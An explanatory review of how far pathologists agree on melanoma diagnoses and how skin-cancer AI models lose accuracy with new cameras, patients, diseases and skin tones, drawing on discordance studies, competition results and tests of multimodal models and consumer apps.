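The German study *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) tested how far pathologists agree, using 792 lesions that doctors at eight university hospitals had removed because they might be melanomas. The hospitals enrolled lesions consecutively, so the collection includes routine cases as well as puzzling ones. Eight pathologists from outside those hospitals, with a median of 34 years' experience, each examined one digitised slide per lesion, along with details such as the patient's age and the site of the lesion. They chose among four diagnoses: invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole, or something else.

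All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%). At least five agreed on 720 (90.9%), and the researchers took the majority's diagnosis as correct. For the other 72, the most experienced of the eight decided alone.

| Panel's diagnosis | Lesions | All eight agreed | No majority | Kappa | Chance that a second panel member agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma | 199 | 49% | 19% | 0.725 | 79% |
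| Melanoma in situ | 73 | 14% | 8% | 0.428 | 48% |
| Mole | 373 | 64% | 5% | 0.742 | 86% |
| Other | 147 | 54% | 7% | 0.807 | 84% |

The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement as follows:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the four diagnoses together, kappa was 0.70. Given how common each diagnosis was, two pathologists guessing at random would have agreed on about 33% of the lesions. A kappa of 0.70 means that the panel's agreement was 70% of the way from 33% to 100%, so two members picked at random agreed on about 80% of the lesions.

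Kappa for a single diagnosis works in a similar way. The panel classified 9% of the lesions as melanoma in situ, so if one member made that diagnosis, a second would have agreed by chance about 9% of the time. Kappa was 0.428, and adding that fraction of the remaining 91 percentage points gives 48%. A second expert would therefore agree with a diagnosis of melanoma in situ only about half the time. The last column of the table comes from this calculation. One panel member diagnosed melanoma in situ in 4.7% of the 792 lesions (about 37) and another in 18.6% (about 147).

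The panel had no majority for 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick (33%), compared with three of the 96 thicker ones. The 33% partly reflects who broke the ties, because that pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and melanoma in situ less often, than anyone else on the panel. Another tie-breaker would probably have labelled some of the 34 differently.

Even so, histopathology added a lot to the clinical diagnosis. The dermatologists' leading diagnosis before surgery differed from the panel's for a third of the lesions. In 35 cases, the panel diagnosed melanoma when the dermatologists had thought another diagnosis more likely.

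### How label errors change a test score

The hospitals' pathologists had reported on every lesion, and the panel's diagnosis differed from theirs in 118 cases (14.9%). Most test sets contain only the local report. A model that matched the panel on every one of these lesions would therefore have a measured accuracy of 85.1% when scored against the local reports.

The loss is smaller if lesions are classified only as melanoma or not melanoma, because many of the changes were between invasive melanoma and melanoma in situ, or between two benign diagnoses. The local pathologists had diagnosed melanoma in 41 lesions where the panel did not, and a mole in 15 where the panel diagnosed melanoma. Measured against the local reports, the perfect model would have a specificity of about 97% and a sensitivity of about 86%, so it would appear to miss one melanoma in seven.

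The same label errors would also lower the dermatologists' scores, so a comparison of software and doctors on the same images is more trustworthy than either score alone. The comparison may still favour the software, because a model trained on reports from one laboratory can learn that laboratory's diagnostic habits, which a dermatologist from another country has had no chance to learn. This might explain a little of the algorithms' larger lead on images from familiar sources in the 2019 contest, though differences in cameras and patients are a more obvious reason.

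The panel is not always right either when it disagrees with the local report. It had only the standard stain, while some local pathologists had immunostains. All eight panel members independently contradicted the local diagnosis in only 11 of the 118 cases. The local diagnosis had been melanoma in nine of those 11. These 11 cases are the closest the study has to clear errors, and they make up 1.4% of the lesions.

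One hospital's reports matched the panel in 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 83% at the five others that supplied more than 25 lesions. That hospital requires two pathologists to confirm every melanoma and routinely uses immunostains on suspicious lesions. It also often examines unclear lesions with a confocal microscope before surgery. Any of these practices could explain the difference, as could an easier mix of lesions.

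Some of the images that software consistently misclassifies may also have wrong labels. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, dermatologists' majority diagnoses of such images agreed with the dataset's labels barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.61 for the control images. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, but it does not prove the labels wrong, because some of the difficult images were blurred and every network had classified the control images correctly.

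### Reading the same slide twice

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) tested a much wider range of pathologists in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*. Elmore had the idea after her own skin biopsy received three different interpretations, from benign to invasive melanoma. The team recruited 187 pathologists in ten US states and gave each one glass slides of 48 lesions from a pool of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without being told that they had seen them before.

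Pathologists used ten different diagnostic terms for the average lesion. Many of these terms imply the same treatment, so the researchers sorted them into five classes, from no further treatment (class I) to wide excision and possibly a lymph node biopsy (class V). They also had three experts agree on a diagnosis for each lesion.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Same pathologist repeats the diagnosis | Second pathologist agrees | Experts would confirm (estimate for ordinary practice) |
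|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly atypical mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II | Moderately atypical mole | 35% | 25% | 26% |
| III | Severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 51% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 78% |

The repeat readings show that differences in training cannot explain all the disagreement. When pathologists reread slides they had placed in class III, they chose another class 40% of the time. A model's score could therefore depend on which of a pathologist's readings it was tested against.

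The pool contained far more difficult lesions than a laboratory normally sees, so the last column shows results that Elmore and colleagues adjusted to an ordinary mix, in which 83% of lesions are class I. With that mix, the experts would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses. The German panel confirmed a similar share of local reports, 85.1%, although the two studies used different categories. The American pathologists had to work from a single slide, without immunostains or a colleague's opinion, so they probably diagnose difficult lesions more accurately in practice.

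### Agreement, biology and harm

Suppose the pathologist reports that the mole on the woman's calf is a melanoma in situ. There are three separate questions about that label:

- Is it reproducible? Another pathologist, or the same one next year, might give a different diagnosis.
- Is it biologically right? The cells may or may not be able to invade deeper tissue and spread.
- Does it predict harm? Left alone, the lesion might never have made her ill in her lifetime.

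Whether pathologists agree on a diagnosis, whether the lesion is malignant, and whether it would harm the patient are separate questions. Eight pathologists can agree on the diagnosis of a lesion that would never have spread. A lesion that would take 30 years to become dangerous is unlikely to harm an 85-year-old patient, even if its cells are truly malignant. Overdiagnosis means diagnosing a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. It can happen even when the pathologist applies the current criteria correctly.

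The evidence for overdiagnosis comes mainly from population trends. Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues (2026), in *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ*, cite Danish records showing that diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women from 1999 to 2019, while the death rate from melanoma showed no significant trend. In Queensland, the United States and Scotland, patients with melanoma in situ were on average at least as old as those with invasive melanoma. If every invasive melanoma began as a detectable melanoma in situ, and every melanoma in situ went on to invade, we would expect the patients with melanoma in situ to be younger.

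Estimates of melanoma overdiagnosis vary widely. One review put it at 29% to 60% of melanomas across the studies it covered, and an American study put it at more than 85% of melanomas in situ among white people in 2018. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* attributes the 29% to 60% range partly to the difficulty of finding unscreened comparison populations, and to ignorance of how untreated lesions develop.

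The pathologist David Elder doubts that melanoma diagnoses rose while deaths held steady mostly because melanoma became more common and doctors removed the extra cancers in time. Screening never finds every cancer, so if dangerous melanomas had multiplied, the ones that doctors missed should have pushed deaths up (Elder (2024), in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*). This is a good reason to think that overdiagnosis is common, but it doesn't show which patients are affected or what the true percentage is.

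Changing diagnostic criteria have contributed too. At Massachusetts General Hospital, pathologists re-read 20-year-old slides without knowing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions once called moles, mostly atypical ones, as melanomas. HAM10000 also spans 20 years, so similar lesions in it may have different labels depending on when a pathologist saw them. Nearly one in four pathologists also diagnose pigmented lesions more severely because they worry about being sued for missing a cancer, according to a finding cited in *Not Your Mother's Melanoma* (Sadrolashrafi and Cotter, 2022).

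### Adamson and Welch's argument

The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the overdiagnosis researcher Gilbert Welch applied these concerns to software. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argued that a model trained on pathologists' labels could make overdiagnosis worse. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model learns to reproduce the labels in its training data.
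2. Those labels come from pathologists, who disagree about where early cancer begins.
3. Some lesions that meet the microscopic definition of cancer will never cause symptoms or death.
4. Software makes examinations faster and cheaper, so doctors will do more of them and find subtler abnormalities.

If the first three are true, a model can be extremely consistent without being any better at identifying the cancers that matter. The fourth implies that more harmless cancers will be diagnosed.

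The first three premises are well supported for melanoma, but they also apply to dermatologists, who learn from pathology reports which lesions to worry about. Software could change how many lesions are examined, so much depends on the fourth premise, which is a prediction about how people will use it. An app that prompts healthy people to have their moles checked could easily add to overdiagnosis. Software that clears harmless lesions from a queue of existing referrals might reduce the number of biopsies.

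They propose keeping pathologists' disagreement in the training data. A diverse panel of pathologists would examine each biopsy, and the model would learn three labels: unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, and disputed. The Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, an opinion article by the two researchers, suggests that doctors and patients could consider less invasive treatment for disputed lesions.

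This seems better than forcing every lesion into one of two categories, but the middle category could be large. In the German study, the pathologists disagreed about 368 of the 792 lesions (46%). The category would be smaller if disagreements about whether a melanoma was in situ or invasive did not count. Its size also depends on the number of pathologists. If each pathologist independently departed from the usual diagnosis for 5% of lesions, a panel of three would be unanimous on 86% of lesions and a panel of eight on 66%.

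It is also unclear what patients should conclude from the middle label. Adamson and Welch say that people with an early cancer should be more optimistic if pathologists disagreed about it. This is plausible because pathologists disagree mostly about thin lesions, which rarely kill. To show that disagreement is reassuring in itself, researchers would have to compare lesions of the same thickness and follow the patients. Alexander, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis*, measured disagreement at a single institution but could not relate it to patients' outcomes because their study was retrospective.

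### Panels, molecular tests and follow-up

Other researchers have proposed improving the labels instead, most simply by having more pathologists assess each case. Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend at least two, though they acknowledge that there may be too few pathologists to do this. When Ronchi and colleagues gave second opinions on 121 lesions referred to their melanoma unit in Naples, the new diagnosis changed the patient's management in 27% of cases. Referred lesions are harder than average, so the share would be lower in routine work.

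A panel gives a more consistent label, but the label still depends on who is on the panel. The German panel tended to give less serious diagnoses than the local pathologists. It changed 68 diagnoses from melanoma to something else or from invasive to in situ, and only about 20 in the opposite direction. In the American test, the experts gave more serious diagnoses than the participants, who chose a lower class than the experts in 42% of readings and a higher one in 6%. After adjustment to an ordinary mix of lesions, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. Greco and colleagues describe research in which dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin, gave more serious diagnoses than general pathologists who read the same lesions.

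Molecular tests look less subjective. One immunostain detects PRAME, a protein that many melanomas produce in large amounts. In a study that Sadrolashrafi and Cotter cite, 83% of primary melanomas stained for it throughout, so the stain is useful supporting evidence but not enough for a diagnosis. Gene sequencing helps modestly with some very hard cases. In *The Impact of Next‐Generation Sequencing on Interobserver Agreement and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jeyakumar, Addo and colleagues (2025) asked 32 experts to diagnose 39 lesions from one notoriously difficult group before and after seeing the genetic results. The experts' agreement on which lesions were melanomas rose from 0.41 to 0.51.

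Elder points out that researchers have mostly checked such tests against expert diagnoses rather than deaths. A test that agreed perfectly with the experts would repeat any mistake they share.

Long follow-up comes closest to answering the question about harm. Elder reports on 161 patients whose melanomas had not begun to form growing clusters in the deeper skin when doctors removed them. All were alive ten years later. In a cancer registry, none of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with thin, very shallow melanomas died of melanoma within seven years. He calls the registry result direct evidence of overdiagnosis.

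Survival after a melanoma diagnosis is weak evidence that the lesion was harmless, because surgeons normally remove such lesions. Patients would survive if the melanomas were harmless or if surgery cured dangerous ones. The same doubt applies to a study of 401 patients with melanoma in situ, described in The ASCO Post's *Clear-Margin Diagnostic Excisional Biopsy May Adequately Treat Melanoma in Situ*. No patient whose surgeon had removed the whole lesion had a metastasis or died of melanoma. To separate the two explanations, doctors would have to leave suspected melanomas in place and watch them, which few patients would accept.

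Follow-up can still identify people who do very well after a simple excision. Elder suggests the provisional name "melanocytic neoplasm of low malignant potential" for their lesions. The criteria include a thickness of no more than 0.8 mm, no dividing cells and no ulceration. Like Adamson and Welch's proposal, this creates a category between cancer and not cancer, but it is based on features linked to survival rather than agreement within a particular panel. It is therefore probably a better basis for advising patients, and it would give software developers a more meaningful label if pathologists can apply the criteria consistently.

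### Where the label is dependable

Histopathology is still a reasonable standard for most lesions. In *Diagnostic discordance among histopathological reviewers of melanocytic lesions*, Hosler, Goldberg and colleagues consider it adequate for most growths of pigment cells, though they identify a difficult subset.

Pathologists are most reliable on thick melanomas, which are also the melanomas most likely to kill. At least seven of the eight German panel members agreed on 89 of the 96 invasive melanomas thicker than 1 mm (93%).

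Diagnoses of clear-cut moles are nearly as reliable. In the American study, the experts would confirm 92% of class I diagnoses and reclassify only 0.5% of the lesions in classes I and II as invasive melanoma.

Pathologists also seem to agree well on basal cell carcinoma, though the evidence is thin. In *Variability in the Histopathological Diagnosis of Non-Melanocytic Lesions Excised to Exclude Melanoma* (Katz, Azzi and colleagues, 2021), five pathologists examined 44 lesions that were not growths of pigment cells. All five recognised each of the four basal cell carcinomas. They used several names for the harmless keratoses and sunspots, which matters little to patients but would lower a model's score in a test with many categories. More seriously, they had difficulty telling seborrhoeic keratosis from early squamous cell carcinoma in five lesions.

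Test results are easier to interpret when researchers report them separately by type and thickness of lesion. Almost any pathologist would agree that a model made an error if it missed a melanoma 3 mm thick. But if it classifies as benign a lesion that one pathologist called melanoma in situ, there is about an even chance that a second pathologist would have chosen a different diagnosis from the first.

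## Why accuracy changes with new cameras, patients and diseases

A network learns which patterns of pixels went with which diagnosis in its training images. Those patterns may predict the diagnosis less reliably if a nurse photographs a mole with a different camera, or if a clinic sees diseases and skin tones that were rare in training. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

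A new hospital usually differs in several ways at once, such as its cameras, patients and diseases, so a fall in accuracy can rarely be traced to one cause. The experiments that best separate these causes date from 2021 to 2024 and used networks that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of products on sale today. The mechanisms still matter because current software also learns from examples.

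### Cameras and image quality

Comparing different photographs of the same lesion is a clean way to test the effect of the camera. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, 2024) did this with patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic. Staff photographed most of the 1,290 lesions through a dermoscope, from 15 cm and from 30 cm. DeepDerm, a network modelled on Esteva's, detected 37% of the cancers through the dermoscope, 30% from 15 cm and 17% from 30 cm.

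Resolution probably explains much of this. DeepDerm works on images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a lesion photographed from twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels unless someone crops the photograph. But ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, did worse on dermoscopic images than on ordinary ones.

Image collections differ in more ways than distance. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed ISIC's 2019 competition, in which 64 teams submitted 129 algorithms that used images alone. The training images came from HAM10000 and a hospital in Barcelona. On new images from these collections, the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% for HAM10000 and 58.8% for Barcelona.

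Much of the fall from 82.0% to 58.8% is again the effect of how the images were selected. Unfamiliar cameras cannot be the main reason, since the algorithms had trained on Barcelona images too. The organisers had designed the Barcelona collection to be closer to ordinary practice, with more varied pictures and more awkward lesions, including lesions without pigment, which the HAM10000 curators had removed. The 25 best algorithms correctly classified 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of those without pigment, and 83% of pigmented moles but only 35% of those without pigment. They often mistook these unpigmented lesions for basal cell carcinomas, which are usually pink. They also recognised only 35% of moles that had a crust.

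### Two pictures of the same mole

Trivial changes to a picture can alter a network's diagnosis. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to tell melanomas from moles and confirmed that the networks matched dermatologists on standard test images. The team then rotated the images, flipped them, or changed the brightness and contrast, none of which affects the correct diagnosis. These changes led to a wrong answer for 6.5% to 22% of the lesions, depending on the test set.

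The scores usually changed very little. For the network described in most detail, the median change was 1.4 percentage points. But even a small change can move a score across the threshold and change the decision. For a set of teledermatology photographs from a Veterans Affairs hospital, the threshold was a 20.9% probability of melanoma. A lesion that scored 20% would be cleared, but the same picture turned on its side might score 22% and be flagged. In that set, 16 of the 101 lesions crossed the threshold in one direction or the other.

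The network was less consistent across real repeat photographs of a lesion than across artificially altered images. Seventy-nine lesions in the set had more than one picture, and for 24 of them (30%) the network flagged one picture and cleared another. Some of these pictures differed in angle or magnification, but others looked almost identical.

A network of this kind has no built-in rule that a mole stays the same when the camera turns, so it has to learn this from examples. Young and colleagues had included rotated and brightened copies in the training data, which is standard practice, but the problem remained. They also tried averaging the network's scores over several altered copies of each test image, and the AUC did not improve. Averaging might still be worthwhile because it could make the answers steadier without improving the AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank lesions.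 Dermatologists might also change their minds between two photographs of the same mole, so the experiment does not show that software is less consistent than doctors.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease. Surgical ink is the standard example, because doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it, and they remove suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones.

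Suppose 20% of the melanomas in a training set have ink beside them, compared with 2% of the moles (invented figures). Ink then multiplies the odds of melanoma by ten, so a network that responds to ink will perform better, including on test images from the same clinic. Now suppose the nurse in the woman's clinic marks every lesion before photographing it, so that the dermatologist knows which one to look at. Ink is unrelated to the diagnosis there, but the network still raises the melanoma score whenever ink appears, and many harmless moles cross the threshold. Young and colleagues cite research in which ink lowered a network's specificity for melanoma.

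Image borders can work in the same way. Many dermoscopes leave a dark ring around the picture, and its width depends on the device and the zoom. If a surgical clinic uses one device and a mole-monitoring programme uses another, the ring shows where the image came from, which in turn predicts the diagnosis.

HAM10000 has this pattern, because Vienna's mole-monitoring system supplied more than half of its moles and hardly any of its melanomas. In the 2019 competition, the 25 best algorithms correctly classified 99% of the moles from that system but labelled every melanoma from it a mole. This result would be expected from a network that had learned what the system's pictures look like. The evidence is not conclusive, because the test set probably had very few melanomas from that source, and melanomas found through monitoring tend to be early and subtle.

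It is hard to guess whether a shortcut will make an algorithm more or less likely to diagnose cancer. In the 2019 competition, the algorithms recognised 53% of the melanomas with pen marks and 71% of those without. They called 23% of the marked melanomas moles, compared with 13% of the unmarked ones. If they had treated ink as a sign of cancer, they should have recognised more of the marked melanomas. Perhaps the ink covered part of the picture, or perhaps the collections also included marked moles that doctors were only monitoring. To find out, researchers would have to add ink to pictures, or remove it, without changing anything else.

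### Diseases missing from training

Most classifiers can only output diagnoses from a fixed list. If a patient has psoriasis and the list does not include it, any diagnosis the classifier gives will be wrong.

We might hope that the scores would at least be low. In the usual design they cannot all be low, because they have to add up to 1. The network first produces a raw number for each diagnosis, then converts these numbers into scores:

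Score for a diagnosis = e^(its raw number) ÷ (sum of e^(raw number) over all the diagnoses)

A network's scores show which diagnosis on its list fits a picture best, but not whether any of them fits. For example, a network with eight diagnoses might give a patch of psoriasis raw numbers of 2 for basal cell carcinoma, 1 for actinic keratosis and 0 for the other six. The score for basal cell carcinoma is then 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72 + 6), or 46%. If 10 were subtracted from all eight raw numbers, the picture would match every diagnosis far less well, but the score for basal cell carcinoma would still be 46%, because the subtraction cancels out.

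The training images in the 2019 competition covered eight diseases. The organisers deliberately included other conditions in the test images: scars, infections, inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, harmless variations in pigment, and some other benign growths. Teams could assign these to a ninth category, "not trained", for which they had received no examples.

Almost all the algorithms failed to recognise unfamiliar images. On average, the 25 best put 11% of these images in the ninth category, where they belonged, which is what random guessing among nine options would achieve. They classified 47% as cancers, mostly basal cell carcinoma. Colour seems to explain many of the errors. The algorithms called 44% of the scars basal cell carcinomas, probably because both are pink, and 31% of the harmless pigment variations melanomas. The winning team had collected extra pictures of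 healthy skin, warts and cysts to train a detector for unfamiliar images, but its algorithm identified only 1.6% of those in the test.

Combalia and colleagues warn that software like this would cause many needless biopsies. That is true if biopsies follow automatically from the software's output, but a GP who recognises a scar will not photograph it for a cancer check. The risk is greater for an app that people use at home, since nobody decides beforehand which lesions are suitable. Dermatologists also found these images difficult when they saw only the picture. Eighteen experts recognised 26% of the unfamiliar images as unfamiliar, while the algorithms recognised 6% on the same test.

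The test could not measure the opposite error, mistaking a cancer for a harmless condition, because the unfamiliar conditions were mainly benign. The AI must also give a rare cancer that is missing from its list one of the listed diagnoses, and some of those are harmless.

A network's confidence score does not reliably show when a lesion is of a type missing from its training data. Young and colleagues tested a network trained only on melanomas and moles with images of actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses. Its confidence that these were melanomas was about as high as for real melanomas. They also tried a training method that allows a network to give no diagnosis. Networks trained this way withheld a diagnosis no more often for the keratoses than for the melanomas.

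### Skin tone

Studies of skin tone mostly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very fair skin that always burns) to type VI (the darkest skin). *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that the scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight and was not meant to measure colour. It also notes that large image collections mostly lack skin tone labels, so nobody can use them to check how a model's accuracy varies with skin tone.

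In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Most of the photographs were taken with a clinic smartphone from about 15 cm. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the team looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. They then tested DeepDerm, ModelDerm and a network trained on HAM10000 on these photographs.

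| | AUC in its original test | AUC on all 656 images | AUC on light skin | AUC on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Several kinds of shift contribute to the fall from the first column to the second. The HAM10000 network, for instance, was trained only on dermoscopic images but tested on smartphone photographs. The Stanford lesions also included uncommon diseases, and a clinician had judged every lesion worth a biopsy. Without the uncommon diseases, the AUCs rose to between 0.64 and 0.74, still far below the original figures.

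The last two columns are more informative about skin tone because of the matching. DeepDerm was no better than chance on dark skin. It detected 69% of the cancers on light skin (about 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (about 11 of 48).

Three dermatologists shown the same photographs also did worse on dark skin, with a sensitivity of 59% against 72% on light skin. The photographs may therefore be part of the problem, since cameras capture redness poorly on dark skin. But a shortage of training examples seems to matter more. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained two of the networks further on images from the new collection, the gap disappeared. DeepDerm's AUC became 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's became 0.74 and 0.77. The extra training images came from the same clinics as the test images, so the improvement might not carry over to another hospital.

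Later results differ on whether accuracy is lower for darker skin. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) tested a network trained on HAM10000 and reported an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.949 for lighter skin and 0.749 for darker skin. This measure also falls when cancers make up a smaller share of the images, so the two groups are comparable only if they contain similar shares. In the MIDAS collection, ModelDerm was more accurate on skin types III to VI (78%) than on types I and II (59%). This comparison also requires similar shares of cancers in the two groups, and only 17% of the patients had skin of types III to VI. Grouping type III with type VI could also hide lower accuracy on the darkest skin.

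Many studies include too few patients with dark skin to show whether accuracy differs for them. *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a prospective study at several German hospitals, enrolled 1,716 patients, of whom three had type V skin and three had type VI.

Skin tone is also associated with where melanomas grow. Acral melanoma, which appears on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, accounts for a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, expect software to do worse on these melanomas if it has trained mainly on other parts of the body and on lighter skin, though they raise this as a concern and did not measure it. Daneshjou and colleagues did not match for body site, so some of what looks like an effect of skin tone could be an effect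 of body site. Mitre, Hosein and colleagues, in *Dermatoscopic features and potential pitfalls of artificial intelligence–based analysis*, studied harmless acral lesions in Black patients at several centres. Researchers can use a sample of harmless lesions to find false alarms, but to find missed melanomas they would need a large collection of acral melanomas on dark skin.

### Four older models on new patients

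MIDAS also shows how much accuracy can fall when cameras, patients and diseases all change at once. Chiou and colleagues enrolled patients before anyone knew the diagnoses, mostly in general dermatology clinics, and tested published models without modifying them. Their main analysis included only the 1,046 lesions with a biopsy result.

| Model | Measure | Earlier result | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
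| ADAE | AUC for melanoma | 0.857 | 0.82 |
| ModelDerm | AUC for cancer | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| HCI | Specificity for cancer | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepDerm | Accuracy across three groups | 72.1% | 43.3% |

The size of the fall varied widely. The earlier result for ADAE, the winner of ISIC's 2020 competition, comes from the PROVE-AI study, published as *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*. ADAE ranked lesions almost as well as before, but at its existing threshold it flagged 87% of the lesions that were not melanomas. DeepDerm's fall was probably smaller than the table shows, because the 72.1% comes from Esteva's original network and DeepDerm is a reconstruction.

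Before the biopsy, the Stanford dermatologists' first-choice diagnoses had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 80% for cancer. They had examined the patients in person, which makes the comparison with the models unequal but closer to the choice a clinic faces. All four models misclassified 27 of the lesions in every picture. The dermatologists were right about 14 of them, so a doctor who checked the software's answers would catch some of the errors the models share, though far from all.

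### Current multimodal models

Newer models have trained on far more varied images, which should make them less sensitive to changes in cameras, patients and diseases. Anriot's study, reported by McNulty, provides some evidence of this, as the foundation model PanDerm clearly outperformed an older network. However, PanDerm is designed specifically for skin, and the models that patients and doctors can most easily try are general-purpose multimodal ones, which accept both images and text.

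*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose multimodal models and three built for medicine or dermatology. The test cases came from three public collections and from Yale, which supplied 5,811 cases in which hospital doctors had asked a dermatologist about an inpatient. Each model had to name up to three possible diagnoses in its own words. The table gives the share of cases in which one of the three was right, for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4.1 and for MedGemma, a medical model and the best of the four with downloadable weights.

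| | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Yale, photographs only | Yale, with the referring doctor's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 32% | 49% | 25% | 39% |
| MedGemma | 27% | 20% | 40% | 13% | 29% |

The patients' diseases seem to explain more of the fall than the photography does. Among the Yale cases, 44% were severe, compared with about 19% in the public collections, and many were complicated, such as widespread reactions to a drug. Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the uneven lighting and cluttered backgrounds of hospital photographs. Their table of results suggests that this is not the main cause, because both models did better on SCIN, a collection of pictures that members of the public took of their own skin, than on the other two public collections. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*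 (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) cites research by Rikhye and others that also found that a different mix of diseases reduces accuracy more than poor image quality does. The models may also have been trained on some of the public images, which would inflate the public scores.

The referring doctor's note helped, but it also introduced errors. GPT-4.1 was right in 47% of cases when the note suggested a diagnosis and 32% when the note did not, so some of the benefit came from repeating the doctor's guess. But of the cases GPT-4.1 had got right from the photographs alone, it got 33% wrong after receiving a note that suggested no diagnosis and 23% wrong after one that did. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

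The study shows that a score on a public collection poorly predicts performance on hospital inpatients. It provides little evidence about the woman with the changing mole, because most of the cases were not suspected skin cancers. The reference standard was a dermatologist's list of likely diagnoses, which is usually weaker than a biopsy, and no second dermatologist attempted the same task. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

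A comparison with doctors makes such low percentages easier to interpret. Dolphin and Knowles took 78 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had each assessed, and found that one dermatologist's first choice matched the combined first choice of the other two 28.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, matched that combined choice 29.1% of the time. On a looser measure, whether any of the listed diagnoses overlapped, the dermatologists scored 74% and the model 68%. Both measures show agreement with other doctors, not correctness. The 78 cases were also harder than average, because the researchers could use only cases where they could tell which dermatologist had given which answer.

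Lynch's test used biopsy results and much stronger general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but a network of a 2015 design beat them by 62% to 42%. Distribution shift probably explains part of the difference, because Lynch had trained the network on 68,011 images from the ISIC Archive, which also supplied the test lesions. He removed every picture of the test lesions and of the same patients from the training set, so the network could not have memorised them, but it had still seen thousands of similar images. The general-purpose models received no such preparation. The test therefore shows that a little specialised training helps a lot on familiar images. To learn which model would do best in a new clinic, someone would have to repeat the test with pictures from outside the archive.

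The errors differed in kind as well as in number. GPT-6 Astra called 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, and 14 of those 75 were melanomas. It was 95% confident that one melanoma with very little pigment was a basal cell carcinoma, a confusion the 2019 algorithms also showed. A patient with that wrong diagnosis would still get treatment. The older network recognised more of the melanomas (13 of 30, against 8 for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Fable 5.1), but it misclassified 14 of the other 17 as moles or seborrhoeic keratoses. Although it was the most accurate of the three models, a clinic that acted only on its first-choice diagnosis would dismiss nearly half the melanomas. With only 30 melanomas, the differences in how many each model recognised could easily be due to chance, but the overall gap of 40 lesions is too large for that.

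### Ten consumer apps

People who use a skin cancer app choose which lesion to photograph, use their own camera and lighting, and have no dermatologist to correct the app's mistakes. Researchers at Northwestern tested ten of these apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients and published the results on 1 December 2026. According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), none of the apps met the study's accuracy benchmarks for both flagging worrying lesions and clearing harmless ones. One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

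Twenty melanomas are enough to show poor sensitivity in that app, because even with a true sensitivity of 20% it would miss all 20 only about once in 87 attempts. But 20 is too few to show that an app is safe, since one that caught them all could still have a true sensitivity of about 83%. Melanoma was also so common among the patients that the study cannot show how many of an app's warnings would be right in ordinary use.

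## From a model's score to the decision to biopsy

In a clinic, as in an app, the share of warnings that are right depends on how common cancer is among the lesions examined and on the threshold chosen for a warning. A good AUC does not determine which threshold to choose. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUC is high enough by itself to call a model useful.

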